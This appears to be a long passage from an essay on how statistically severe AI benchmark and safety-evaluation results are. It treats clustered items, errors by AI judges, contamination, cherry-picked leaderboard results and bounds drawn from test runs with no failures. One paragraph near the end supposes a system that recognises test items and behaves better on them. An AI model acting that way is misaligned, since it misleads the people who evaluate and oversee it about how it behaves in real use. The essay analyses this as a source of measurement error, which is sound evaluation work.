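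The same paper contains evidence that this correction is too strong. De Silva and colleagues also calculated intervals directly from each model's accuracy on each rule, and these average ±4.1 points, about three times the ordinary width instead of the six times implied by the correction. If ρ were really 0.896, models would get nearly all of a rule's questions right or nearly all wrong. Yet on average only 18.8% of rules had an accuracy of at least 90% or at most 10%. The published spread in accuracy between rules suggests a ρ of roughly 0.2 to 0.25, which gives a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample size of about 500. Perhaps 0.896 describes the reliability of a rule's average over 45 questions, which is much higher than the correlation between two single questions.

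The difference affects severity. In the running example, a design effect of 10 would raise the severity of "at most 2.5%" from 0.90 to about 0.99. Either way, the benchmark has far fewer than 5,180 independent questions. The top two models are hard to tell apart by any method, with a p-value of 0.15 if the questions are independent and 0.51 if the rule is the unit of analysis.

ρ also depends on whether testers use the raw scores or only record which scores pass a threshold. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) uses 11,873 reading questions about 1,204 paragraphs from SQuAD 2.0. A model scored each question on how likely it was to have no answer. Within paragraphs, these scores had an intraclass correlation of about zero (−0.003). But when the researchers recorded only whether each score was in the top tenth, the correlation was 0.064, well above what shuffling the questions between paragraphs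 would produce. A safety team could miss this dependence if it measured the correlation in a grader's raw scores but reported the share of scores over a danger threshold. The paper doesn't convert the correlation into an effective sample size, because many paragraphs come from the same article and so are not independent either.

Repeated runs can inflate a sample as much as templates can. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 responses by giving 120 prompts to four models five times each. With ρ = 0.258, the design effect is 5.9 and the effective sample size is 407. The smaller sample size applies to overall rates and to comparisons between prompts, but not to comparisons between models, which are more precise because every model answered the same prompts.

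Repeated grading by an AI judge adds even less, because a judge that misreads an answer once will probably misread it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) asked seven models to judge whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated 250 items ten times with each of three versions of the prompt, giving 52,500 judgements in total. On the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings of an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More ratings would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is at most 2 here.

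Zhang and Martinez also estimated how often a judge accepts a wrong answer, using a standard statistical model that treats repeated ratings as independent once the true label is given. In 42 combinations of judge, prompt and data, the model's 95% intervals never contained the rate calculated from human labels.

Sometimes nobody has recorded which items belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) looked for groups by converting prompts into numerical representations of their meaning and measuring how tightly these clustered. On their scale, 0.5 means random scatter and 1 means strong clustering. All 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined, including sets of maths, coding and safety prompts, scored above 0.6. In a closer study of four security tests, they found 1.3 to 5.6 times as many prompts as clusters.

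These ratios are not design effects. They would match the loss of information only if all the prompts in a cluster had the same chance of success and a second prompt added no information. Prompts with similar wording can also produce quite different results, so the clustering scores are more useful as a warning than as an estimate of ρ.

### Repairs, and too few sources

The simplest repair is a clustered standard error, which Miller's paper on error bars recommends for questions that share a passage. The testers subtract the overall failure rate from each result and add the differences within each group. They square the group totals, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n. If failures cluster, some group totals are large, which increases the standard error. The testers can use this standard error instead of the binomial one in the severity calculation, without estimating ρ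 separately.

A cluster bootstrap does the same job by simulation. It draws whole groups at random, with replacement, until it has as many groups as the original evaluation, then recalculates the failure rate. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of these rates shows how much the result depends on which groups happened to be in the evaluation.

Hierarchical models describe the groups explicitly. Zhang and Martinez gave each item its own chance of acceptance by the judge and added a single parameter for the correlation. On the balanced data, this raised the coverage of nominal 95% intervals to 90% for two of the main quantities.

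Llewellyn and colleagues' model estimates a success rate for each cluster of prompts and averages the clusters with equal weight. In their tests, it reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. But equal weighting changes the quantity being estimated, and in one test it moved the estimated success rate from 31% to 26%. The model's intervals are also often narrower than the ordinary ones, even though it corrects for dependence. It accounts for uncertainty about the clusters in the benchmark but not for the variation that a new set of clusters would bring, so its intervals are probably too narrow for estimates about requests in general.

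Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap estimate how much groups differ using only the groups in the evaluation. This is easy with the running example's 2,000 groups, but some benchmarks have only a handful. To test the effect of having few groups, Qiu drew 1,000 sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic for each of four designs and checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained a small maths model's score on the full pool.

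| Design | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage assuming independence | Coverage with a cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, an interval that assumes independence contains the true value only slightly more than half the time. A bootstrap interval does better but still misses the true value three times as often as it should.

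Results were worse for SWE-bench Verified, where Qiu used the published results of 129 AI systems and drew 40 tasks at a time. The bootstrap's coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With one repository, every resample contains the same tasks, so the interval has no width. Ignoring the dependence would have given 83% coverage in that case, because tasks from the same repository are only weakly related (ρ is about 0.04).

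Qiu takes ρ from other data, such as a pilot study or earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. For GSM-Symbolic, a pilot with 15 other source questions brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. For SWE-bench, the results of ten earlier systems brought it to 94% or 95%, even with one repository.

Borrowing ρ from earlier models does not always work. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the correction was not enough, and coverage with ten templates was only 76%. On SWE-bench, ρ varied about tenfold between systems, from 0.007 to 0.073. A new model's failures may cluster where its predecessors' did not, so a safety team should recalculate ρ from the new results whenever they include enough groups.

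A better remedy is to collect more sources in the first place. With ρ = 0.74, the value for GSM-Symbolic, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%. Doubling the number of templates would lower it by about 29%. (Neither helps if the items misrepresent the requests that the target concerns.)

Testers also have to decide which groups would change if they repeated the evaluation. Qiu divided the problems in MATH-500, another maths benchmark, into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each draw took all its problems from 12 randomly chosen groups, the design effect was large. When every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, ordinary intervals needed no correction and had 99% coverage. Severity describes what would happen in hypothetical repetitions of a test, so the same data can need a large correction or none, depending on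 what those repetitions keep fixed.

### Testing the assumption of independence

Spanos advises testing a model's assumptions and replacing the model if they fail. He is sceptical of adjusting the error probabilities of a misspecified model, because the actual ones are unknown. That seems too strict when testers know which template each item came from and have many templates, since a clustered standard error then directly estimates the variance that the independence assumption leaves out. In the example with a missing trend, by contrast, a wider interval would still have had the wrong centre.

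Testing the assumptions brings back the large-sample problem. The straight-line test that Berkson and Fisher argued over is what Spanos calls a misspecification test. Calling it that doesn't resolve the objection Berkson made to Fisher, that with sufficient numbers such tests "become sensitive tests", and the same objection applies to tests of independence.

The running example's 2,000 groups of 50 contain 2.45 million pairs of items from the same group. If the items are independent, the standard error of the estimated ρ is about 1/√2,450,000, or 0.0006. A one-sided 5% test for dependence would have 80% power to detect a ρ of 0.0016. Dependence that weak raises the standard error of the failure rate by 4% and increases the actual error rate of the testers' 5% test to about 5.7%. A team that abandoned the binomial model after every such rejection would be treating detectable dependence as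 if it were large, which is the mistake that severity is supposed to prevent.

With only 1,000 items in 20 groups, the test can instead miss dependence that matters. It reaches the same power only when ρ is roughly 0.016, and that much dependence raises the standard error by a third. Spanos considers missing a real violation more serious than raising a false alarm in misspecification testing, because the modeller gets another chance to correct a false alarm when choosing a new model.

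In a passage that Mayo reprinted on her blog as *Lifting a piece from Spanos’ contribution will usefully add to the mix* (2012), Spanos judges whether a departure from a model's assumptions is trivial by the gap between actual and nominal error probabilities, not by the gap between the assumed model and the true one. He says the analyst must show that the gap in error probabilities is small, and he rejects vague assurances that small departures are harmless.

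This is a margin for dependence, which the testers can work out from the claim they want to make. With groups of 50, they need to rule out a ρ of 0.47 or more to keep a severity of 0.95 for "at most 2.5%", and a ρ above 0.018 to keep their rejection of the 2.0% target. A ρ of 0.0016 would change neither conclusion, even if a test detected it beyond doubt. But the margin is smaller for larger groups. In Kotawala's subject-level correction, a median ρ of only 0.001 nearly doubled the variance because each subject had about 859 questions.

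Such a check covers only the groupings that testers think to examine. In *Statistical Model Validation*, Spanos describes exam scores that looked independent when he plotted them alphabetically by student name. When he plotted them by seating position, neighbouring scores were alike, which he attributed to cheating. For test items, the equivalent of seating position is the template, document or earlier item each one came from, and testers who have no record of this may have no way to find the dependence.

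## When the test items do not represent what the claim is about

A clustered standard error can correct for items that are too alike, but not for items that differ, as a group, from what the claim is about. Before calculating a severity, the testers have to decide which failure rate they mean. "The system fails at most 2.5% of the time" could refer to these 100,000 items, to other items of the same kind, or to the requests that users will send. The same 2,100 failures can support these three claims to very different degrees.

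### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (on a fixed set of items) from generalized accuracy (on all similar items). It uses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam).

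According to NIST, the usual standard error gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy, but the intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The reason is that results vary both within and between items. If item i has a probability pᵢ of producing a failure, and the average of these probabilities is P, then

P(1 − P) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The average on the right measures how inconsistent the system is when it gets the same item twice, and the variance measures how much the items differ from one another. The usual formula includes differences between items, but these add no uncertainty for someone who cares only about this set of items, because any repetition would use the same items.

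Suppose that the system in the running example always fails on 1,800 of the items, fails half the time on another 600, and never fails on the rest. It will average 2,100 failures, with a standard deviation of √(600 × 0.25) ≈ 12 instead of 45. The 90% confidence interval for these exact items is then 2.08% to 2.12%, compared with 2.03% to 2.17% for similar items in general. The claim that the rate is above 2.05% has a severity of more than 0.999 for the fixed set and 0.87 for the wider population. (The testers would have to run the items more than once to find this out.)

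For the same reason, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer can then truthfully say that one model beats the other on GPQA-Diamond, while a buyer has little evidence that it would do so on a new set of similar questions.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have long used. The models estimate a capability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question, and treat the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. When the assumptions hold, the estimates of generalized accuracy are close to the simple averages but have narrower intervals.

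The statistical models also show where the variation comes from. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a set of AI models averaged roughly 83%. In "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, the AI models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, the questions differed less in difficulty and the AI models were less consistent. The "Penguins in a Table" score would therefore gain more precision from additional questions, and the "Formal Fallacies" score would gain more from repeated runs.

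The same issue applies to graders. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' replies, reports a reliability of 0.93 for a panel of three models if they are taken to represent AI raters in general, and 0.98 if the claim is only about this panel's ratings. According to the tutorial, the higher figure supports only the narrower claim, and researchers should state which claim they are making.

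Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark. A mixed model cannot show whether users' requests resemble those questions.

### Errors in grading

*What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) observes that recent calls for confidence intervals on AI evaluations focus mainly on the uncertainty from a finite sample. Adding test items reduces that uncertainty but doesn't reduce systematic error, which pushes the result in the same direction each time.

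Suppose an AI judge grades the running example. It wrongly flags 0.2% of good answers as failures and misses 5% of the real failures. If the system is exactly on target, it gives 2,000 bad answers, of which the judge flags 1,900, and 98,000 good ones, of which the judge flags 196. The total is 2,096, or about 2.1%. Feng and colleagues give the general formula, where FPR is the share of good answers that the judge flags and TPR is the share of bad ones:

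judged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate = 0.002 + 0.948 × 0.02 = 0.02096

The "significant" excess of 100 failures is almost exactly what this judge would report for a system that meets its target. By most standards the judge is excellent. Its Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, would be about 0.93 against perfect human labels. Yet it makes the testers' 5% test much too likely to fault a system that is exactly on target, and more items make this worse:

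| Items | Chance of a false rejection with this judge |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% |

To allow for the judge's errors, the testers can convert each boundary into a judged rate before they calculate the severity. A true rate of 2.05% becomes a judged rate of 2.14%, and the severity of "above 2.05%" falls from 0.87 to 0.17. The severity of "above 2.0%" falls from 0.99 to 0.54. Reporting the original figures to two decimal places would therefore be false precision. The claim that the rate is at most 2.5% still has a severity of practically 1, because the judge's errors shift the result by much less than the margin.

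The testers can also run the formula backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, which for failures is

true rate = (judged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.021 − 0.002) / 0.948 ≈ 2.004%

After this correction, the data no longer agree with the claim "above 2.05%", so the claim fails condition S-1 as well as S-2.

The testers don't know the judge's error rates exactly and have to estimate them from answers that people have labelled. Feng and colleagues add the uncertainty of those estimates to the standard error. If people label 5,000 of the answers, including about 100 failures, the standard error of the judged rate doubles to about 0.09 percentage points. Grading more items with the judge alone could not bring it below 0.076. With only 500 labels, the severity of the claim "at most 2.5%" drops to roughly 0.96, and even that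 figure is unreliable because the 500 would include only about one good answer that the judge wrongly flagged. At this point the testers would learn more from another thousand human labels than from another million judged items.

Reusing a judge's error rates from one system for another saves labels, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a correction with shared error rates could confidently favour the worse model. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so a small difference magnifies any mistake in the error rates. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, one judge had a difference of 0.38 when grading one model and 0.09 when grading another. In the running example the division matters little, but good answers outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even a small mistake in the rate at which the judge flags good answers affects the result. If the judge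 flagged 0.1% of this system's good answers instead of 0.2%, the corrected rate would be 2.11%.

An LLM judge's scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations by Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, a judge that graded answers as pass or fail with a kappa of 0.81 could produce false positives about 37% of the time. For most measures of agreement on numerical ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was high, around 0.8 to 0.9. This is probably because a consistent judge adds too little noise to mask its bias, which would make it another case of excess power. Arawjo recommends always correcting the scores with a random sample of human labels.

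Automatic tests make systematic errors too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming tasks, chosen because an earlier model often failed them. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, such as tests that required a function name not given in the task. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. By comparison, the binomial standard error for the best score at the time, 80.9%, is only 1.8 points.

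### Test items in the training data

The same audit found that the models had been trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning used information from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI no longer reports scores on this benchmark.

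Contamination of this kind breaks condition S-2. A model without the skill would probably have scored lower if it had not seen the answers. Because it has seen them, a high score is no longer improbable, and the binomial formula does not account for this.

Developers usually filter copies of test items out of their training data, but reworded versions get through. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for examples that would teach a model to solve a test item without repeating its text. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

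They then trained models on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. When these made up four in every 10,000 training examples, which they estimate is a realistic rate, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. At a higher rate, the gain was about 20 points, but scores on a related detective-story benchmark did not improve. That comparison is weak because Olmo scored close to chance on the detective stories. The researchers also found no MuSR duplicates in the data they searched, so the 10-point gain shows how much contamination could raise a score, not how much it raised Olmo's.

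This makes the problem harder to fix by writing new items. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Secret items prevent models from memorising the answers. But if training on one half of a benchmark helps with the unseen half, secret items in the same style may not show that the skill is narrow. The higher score then measures generalized accuracy fairly but reasoning poorly.

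Psychologists have studied this gap between a score and an ability under the name of validity. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) apply the psychologists' theory to benchmarks. They argue that generalizing from a score to similar items requires test data that are independent of the model, items that are independent draws from one population, and a large enough sample, though they accept weaker versions of these conditions for some purposes. Making a benchmark bigger helps only with the sample size. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* likewise argues that larger item pools and tighter intervals give no evidence about whether a score reflects the ability itself.

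The further a claim goes beyond the test, the more additional evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra questions. It is much weaker evidence of human-expert mathematical reasoning, which would need support from other kinds of test.

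The severity principle still applies to such claims, because one can ask whether a system without the ability would have scored lower, but there is no method for calculating the probability that it would have. Freiesleben and Zezulka instead propose a four-step argument: define the inference, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. A severity figure can be part of the evidence, but it applies to the claim about similar items.

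### Reporting the best of several results

A developer who tests 20 versions of a system and reports the best one benefits from luck. Suppose the running example's 2,100 failures came from the best of 20 versions. If only one version had been tested, the claim that its true failure rate is at most 2.2% would have a severity of 0.98. But if all 20 truly failed 2.2% of the time and their results were independent, at least one would have 2,100 failures or fewer 27% of the time, so the severity is only 0.73. The result still meets condition S-1 but no longer meets S-2. The claim of "at most 2.5%" is still well supported, because a system with a higher failure rate would be unlikely to have so few failures even as the best of any plausible number of versions.

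People make this kind of selection whenever they look at who tops a leaderboard. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that it inflates the leading score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points on 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models, correcting for it lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than this 0.9-point correction.

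Their method repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, ranks all the models on each set, and measures how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. It then scales this excess down to estimate the excess for a benchmark of the full size. To check the method, they picked winners on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winning score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

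Unlike a judge's bias, this inflation shrinks as the benchmark grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. It is also fairly easy to correct when all the candidates' results are available, but often they are not. In a simulation for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), privately testing 20 variants of a model and publishing the best added about 50 points to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 in this way before one release.

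Yang and Chen calculate how many variants a developer could have hidden before a published lead would lose its statistical support. They don't try to estimate how many were actually hidden. The limit depends on how similar the variants are, because near-identical variants provide few extra chances of a high score by luck. Over a range of plausible correlations, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

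This sensitivity analysis is useful, but it can't determine which correlation is right. For one family of models, the correlation between overall scores was 0.46 when Yang and Chen resampled questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in one of the benchmarks. But this issue doesn't arise for most leaderboard claims. Of 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard beats the next, 391 lacked statistical support even before Yang and Chen allowed for hidden variants.

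Picking the best of several runs of a single system does less harm, because the items stay the same and only the system's inconsistency makes the results vary. With the standard deviation of 12 failures from the earlier example, the best of five runs would have about 14 fewer failures than average, a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point. The effect can be much larger in a small evaluation of an inconsistent system, but averaging all the runs removes it.

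Prompts are more difficult because people often revise them after seeing the results. Arawjo tried eight prompts for sorting customer-support messages and found that picking the top scorer on 20 items would select an inferior prompt 43% of the time. If the candidates are fixed in advance, testers can choose a prompt using one set of items and report its score on another. If people write each new prompt in response to the last set of scores, the number of candidates isn't well defined, and Yang and Chen exclude such cases from their guarantee. The only clean solution in those cases is to use fresh items.

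### Items unlike real use

In comments on draft NIST guidance, researchers at Princeton University draw on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. They say their preliminary findings fit a growing number of field reports in which AI agents do worse in practice than on benchmarks. One possible reason is that the mix of requests in practice differs from the mix in the benchmarks.

Suppose 90% of the running example's items are routine requests, with a failure rate of 1.5%, and 10% are difficult ones, with a failure rate of 7.5%. The overall rate is 2.1%. If 20% of users' requests are difficult, the system will fail 2.7% of the time in real use, and the claim of "at most 2.5%" would be false even though its severity is practically 1. The claim fails S-1 because results weighted to match real use do not agree with it.

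If the testers know the real mix of requests, they can reweight the results. Otherwise, they can calculate that the claim holds if fewer than one request in six is difficult, and ask someone who knows the product whether that is likely. Neither approach works for kinds of request the evaluation leaves out. If the system always failed on those requests, they would need to make up only 0.4% of real use to push the overall failure rate past 2.5%.

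A system that recognises tests is a more awkward case, because it behaves differently on the test even when the items are realistic. Suppose it recognises a share w of the items and never fails on those. Its failure rate on the other items, and in real use, is then 2.1% / (1 − w). This reaches 2.5% when w is 16%, so the margin claim would be false if the system recognised more than about a sixth of the items. Memorised safe answers would have the same effect. Either one breaks S-2, because a system that often fails in use could still do well on the test.

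Adding more items of the same kind would not help, nor would adding new ones that the system could also recognise. The sensitivity analysis is only as good as the estimate of w. The best check is probably to compare test results with real traffic after release, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did for OpenAI's models, but by then people are already using the system.

### Mayo's audit

Mayo's answer to all these problems is to audit the test before trusting its error probabilities. According to Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, the auditor checks that the statistical model's assumptions are approximately true and that the error probabilities are relevant to the claim. The auditor also checks both reported and unreported work for "biasing selection effects", such as trying many analyses and reporting one.

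For a public benchmark, an outsider can do only part of this:

| What to check | What a developer can do | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | Have people relabel a random sample | The same, if the responses are public |
| Contamination | Search the training data | Probe the model, which can reveal contamination but not rule it out |
| Selection | Keep a record of every version, prompt and run | Calculate how many hidden versions a claim could survive |
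| Match with real use | Compare the items with actual requests | Compare them with any public usage data |
| Recognition of tests | Compare results before and after release | Very little |

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, tried something similar with the public documents of 26 benchmarks. They list 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 possible safeguards. Every benchmark had significant weaknesses in at least one of five areas. (They use "severity" for how bad the consequences would be, which is unrelated to Mayo's term.) Five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, and all five agreed on 117 of the 196 safeguards. Many of the disagreements were reviewers' mistakes or matters of judgement, so two careful auditors might well reach different conclusions.

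Requiring a complete audit before reporting any severity figure seems too strict, because hardly any public benchmark would qualify. An outsider who can check the grading but not the training data can still report a severity for a claim about how often the system fails on similar items, as long as the report doesn't present the result as a measure of ability or of performance in use.

An audit can also introduce its own bias if people recheck only the answers flagged as failures. This is a natural choice, because there are few of them and the developer wants to know whether they are real. In the running example, if the system fails at exactly its 2.0% target rate, the judge would typically flag 2,096 answers. People would clear the 196 good ones and leave 1,900 failures, a rate of 1.9%. Because nobody looked for the 100 failures that the judge missed, the false claim that the system does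 better than its target would have an apparent severity of 0.99.

Planning the audit in advance helps only if the plan is specific. Rubin argues that a plan which lets researchers depart from it in response to the data has an unknown error rate, because nobody can say how often they would do so in repetitions of the study. This problem affects a rule that lets testers drop "broken" items after seeing the results, but not a rule to recheck every flagged answer and a random 5,000 of the others. Those 5,000 would contain only about five missed failures, though, so the estimate of the total number the judge missed would have a standard error of about 44, as large as that of the original count.

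## What a safety evaluation with no observed failures supports

The testers in the running example counted 2,100 failures, but they may find none when they look for something rarer and worse, such as the system giving one customer's data to another. Finding none would not prove that the system never does this. Treating it as proof is the fallacy of acceptance, which is easier to commit after a large evaluation because no failures in 100,000 items sounds conclusive.

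### The severity of a clean result

A clean result, meaning one with no observed failures, can support an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the true rate is p₁ and the items are independent. The system passes any one item with probability 1 − p₁, and all n of them with probability (1 − p₁)ⁿ. Every other outcome includes at least one failure, which is less favourable to the claim that the rate is at most p₁. The severity of that claim is therefore

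SEV(rate ≤ p₁) = 1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ

This is the earlier binomial formula with k = 0. If the formula counted ties, meaning other runs with no failures, as less favourable results, every claim would have a severity of 1. It doesn't count them, so the claim that the system never fails has a severity of zero however many items it passes, because a system with a small enough failure rate would almost certainly have passed them too.

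AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the claim that it complies with at most 1% of such requests has a severity of 0.99. The severity is 0.41 for "at most 0.1%" and 0.05 for "at most 0.01%". A model that complied with one harmful request in a thousand would still refuse all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

To find the smallest rate that a clean result can rule out at a severity of 0.95, one sets (1 − p₁)ⁿ equal to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p₁) ≈ −3.00. For small rates ln(1 − p₁) is almost exactly −p₁, so

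p₁ ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. For 520 prompts it gives 0.58%, and the exact answer is 0.57%. The same calculation gives the number of items that testers need:

| Failure rate to rule out | Severity 0.95, no failures | Severity 0.99, no failures | Severity 0.95, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
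| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | about 4.7 million |

Testers who run only the minimum of 2,995 items take a risk, because a single failure would lower the severity of the claim "at most 1 in 1,000" from 0.95 to 0.80.

With the running example's 100,000 items, a result with no failures rules out failure rates above about 1 in 33,000. At that rate, a service that handles ten million requests a day would leak data about 300 times a day. Running three million items would take only about five hours at the speed that Mitra reports for Spark-LLM-Eval. Writing three million independent prompts is much harder, because prompts from shared templates have a smaller effective sample size.

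### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur asks how far a clean result should move someone's belief between the hypothesis that the failure rate is an elevated p₁ and the hypothesis that it is an acceptable r × p₁, where r is usually 0.5. The paper concludes that skilled attacks can be much better evidence than larger benchmarks. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research lab of a security company that might welcome this conclusion, but the argument is mathematical and anyone can check it.

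The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − r × p₁)]ⁿ

The strength of the evidence depends on the probability of seeing no failures at the elevated failure rate, divided by the same probability at the acceptable rate. A ratio of 1 is no evidence for either rate, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable one. With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would still think the elevated rate 44% probable. If the rates are 1% and 0.5% instead, the ratio is 0.07 and that probability falls to 7%.

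Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of an evaluation as the most that one result can move the odds within a fixed budget. In the direction of safety, the best possible result is no failures on all N items that the budget allows. For small rates, the logarithm of Λ₀ is then about −N × p₁ × (1 − r). If a decision-maker wants a ratio of τ or lower, the elevated rate must be at least

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)]

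With a budget of 100,000 items, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, this rate is about 1 in 72,000. If a harm is rarer than that, finding no failures in all 100,000 items would reduce the odds that the risk is elevated by less than half. Kaur argues that for such harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. It is unknown whether any particular danger, such as help with chemical weapons, falls below this rate, and Kaur does not claim that one does.

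The budget of 100,000 is an assumption. OpenAI's deployment simulation covered about 1.3 million conversations. If those conversations were independent, the boundary would fall to about one in a million.

Testers can also broaden what they count as a failure. Kaur points out that a judge that flags borderline responses will find more failures, which can lift a category above the boundary. But if the judge flags nothing, testers can still only bound the rate of serious responses at about 3/n, unless they know what share of borderline responses are serious.

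The required ratio τ depends on the prior odds and on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and thinks that deploying an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Deploying and delaying have equal expected harm when the odds of elevated risk are 1 to 100, so τ is 0.01. The evaluation then needs 915 prompts with no failures if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

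### What severity and likelihood ratios have in common

The two measures are closely related. The top of Kaur's fraction, raised to the power n, is one minus the severity of "at most p₁", and the bottom is one minus the severity of "at most r × p₁". So

Λ₀ = [1 − SEV(rate ≤ p₁)] / [1 − SEV(rate ≤ r × p₁)]

Both therefore give a clean result more weight when there are more items and less when the harm is rarer. If r is 0.5, the likelihood ratio is roughly the square root of one minus the severity. A severity of 0.95 then gives a ratio of about 0.22, which shifts the odds by a factor of about 4.5. Many readers would probably expect a larger shift from a severity of 0.95. The regulator who wants a ratio of 0.01 needs a severity of about 0.9999.

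Calculating severity requires only one rate, the highest that the testers would tolerate. A likelihood ratio requires a second rate for comparison, and its value depends on which rate is chosen. If the acceptable rate were nine-tenths of the elevated one instead of half, a clean result with a severity of 0.95 would have a ratio of 0.74 and hardly change anyone's opinion. A decision also requires prior odds and a judgment of how bad each possible mistake would be, and a developer and a regulator may never agree on these. Testers can report severity without that agreement, but the regulator can't decide whether to allow a release from severity alone.

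### When one failure outweighs a clean result

One failure in n items has the likelihood ratio

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − r × p₁)]ⁿ⁻¹

The first factor comes from the failure and favours the elevated rate, while the second comes from the n − 1 passes and favours the acceptable rate. On a logarithmic scale, one failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when p₁ is about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is lower than this, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. At 0.01%, for example, one failure nearly doubles the odds of the elevated rate, and a clean result lowers them by less than 3%.

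Kaur concludes that above the crossing point a clean result outweighs a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 when the elevated rate is 1%. The algebra is right, but the comparison is easy to misread, because at that rate both results are evidence for the acceptable rate. The testers would expect about five failures in 520 prompts if the elevated rate were true, so a single failure moves the odds towards the acceptable rate by a factor of about 7, and a clean result moves them by a factor of about 14. The two results favour different rates, with the clean one stronger, only when the elevated rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. Severity supports a similar conclusion, since the claim "at most 1%" still has a severity of 0.97 after one failure.

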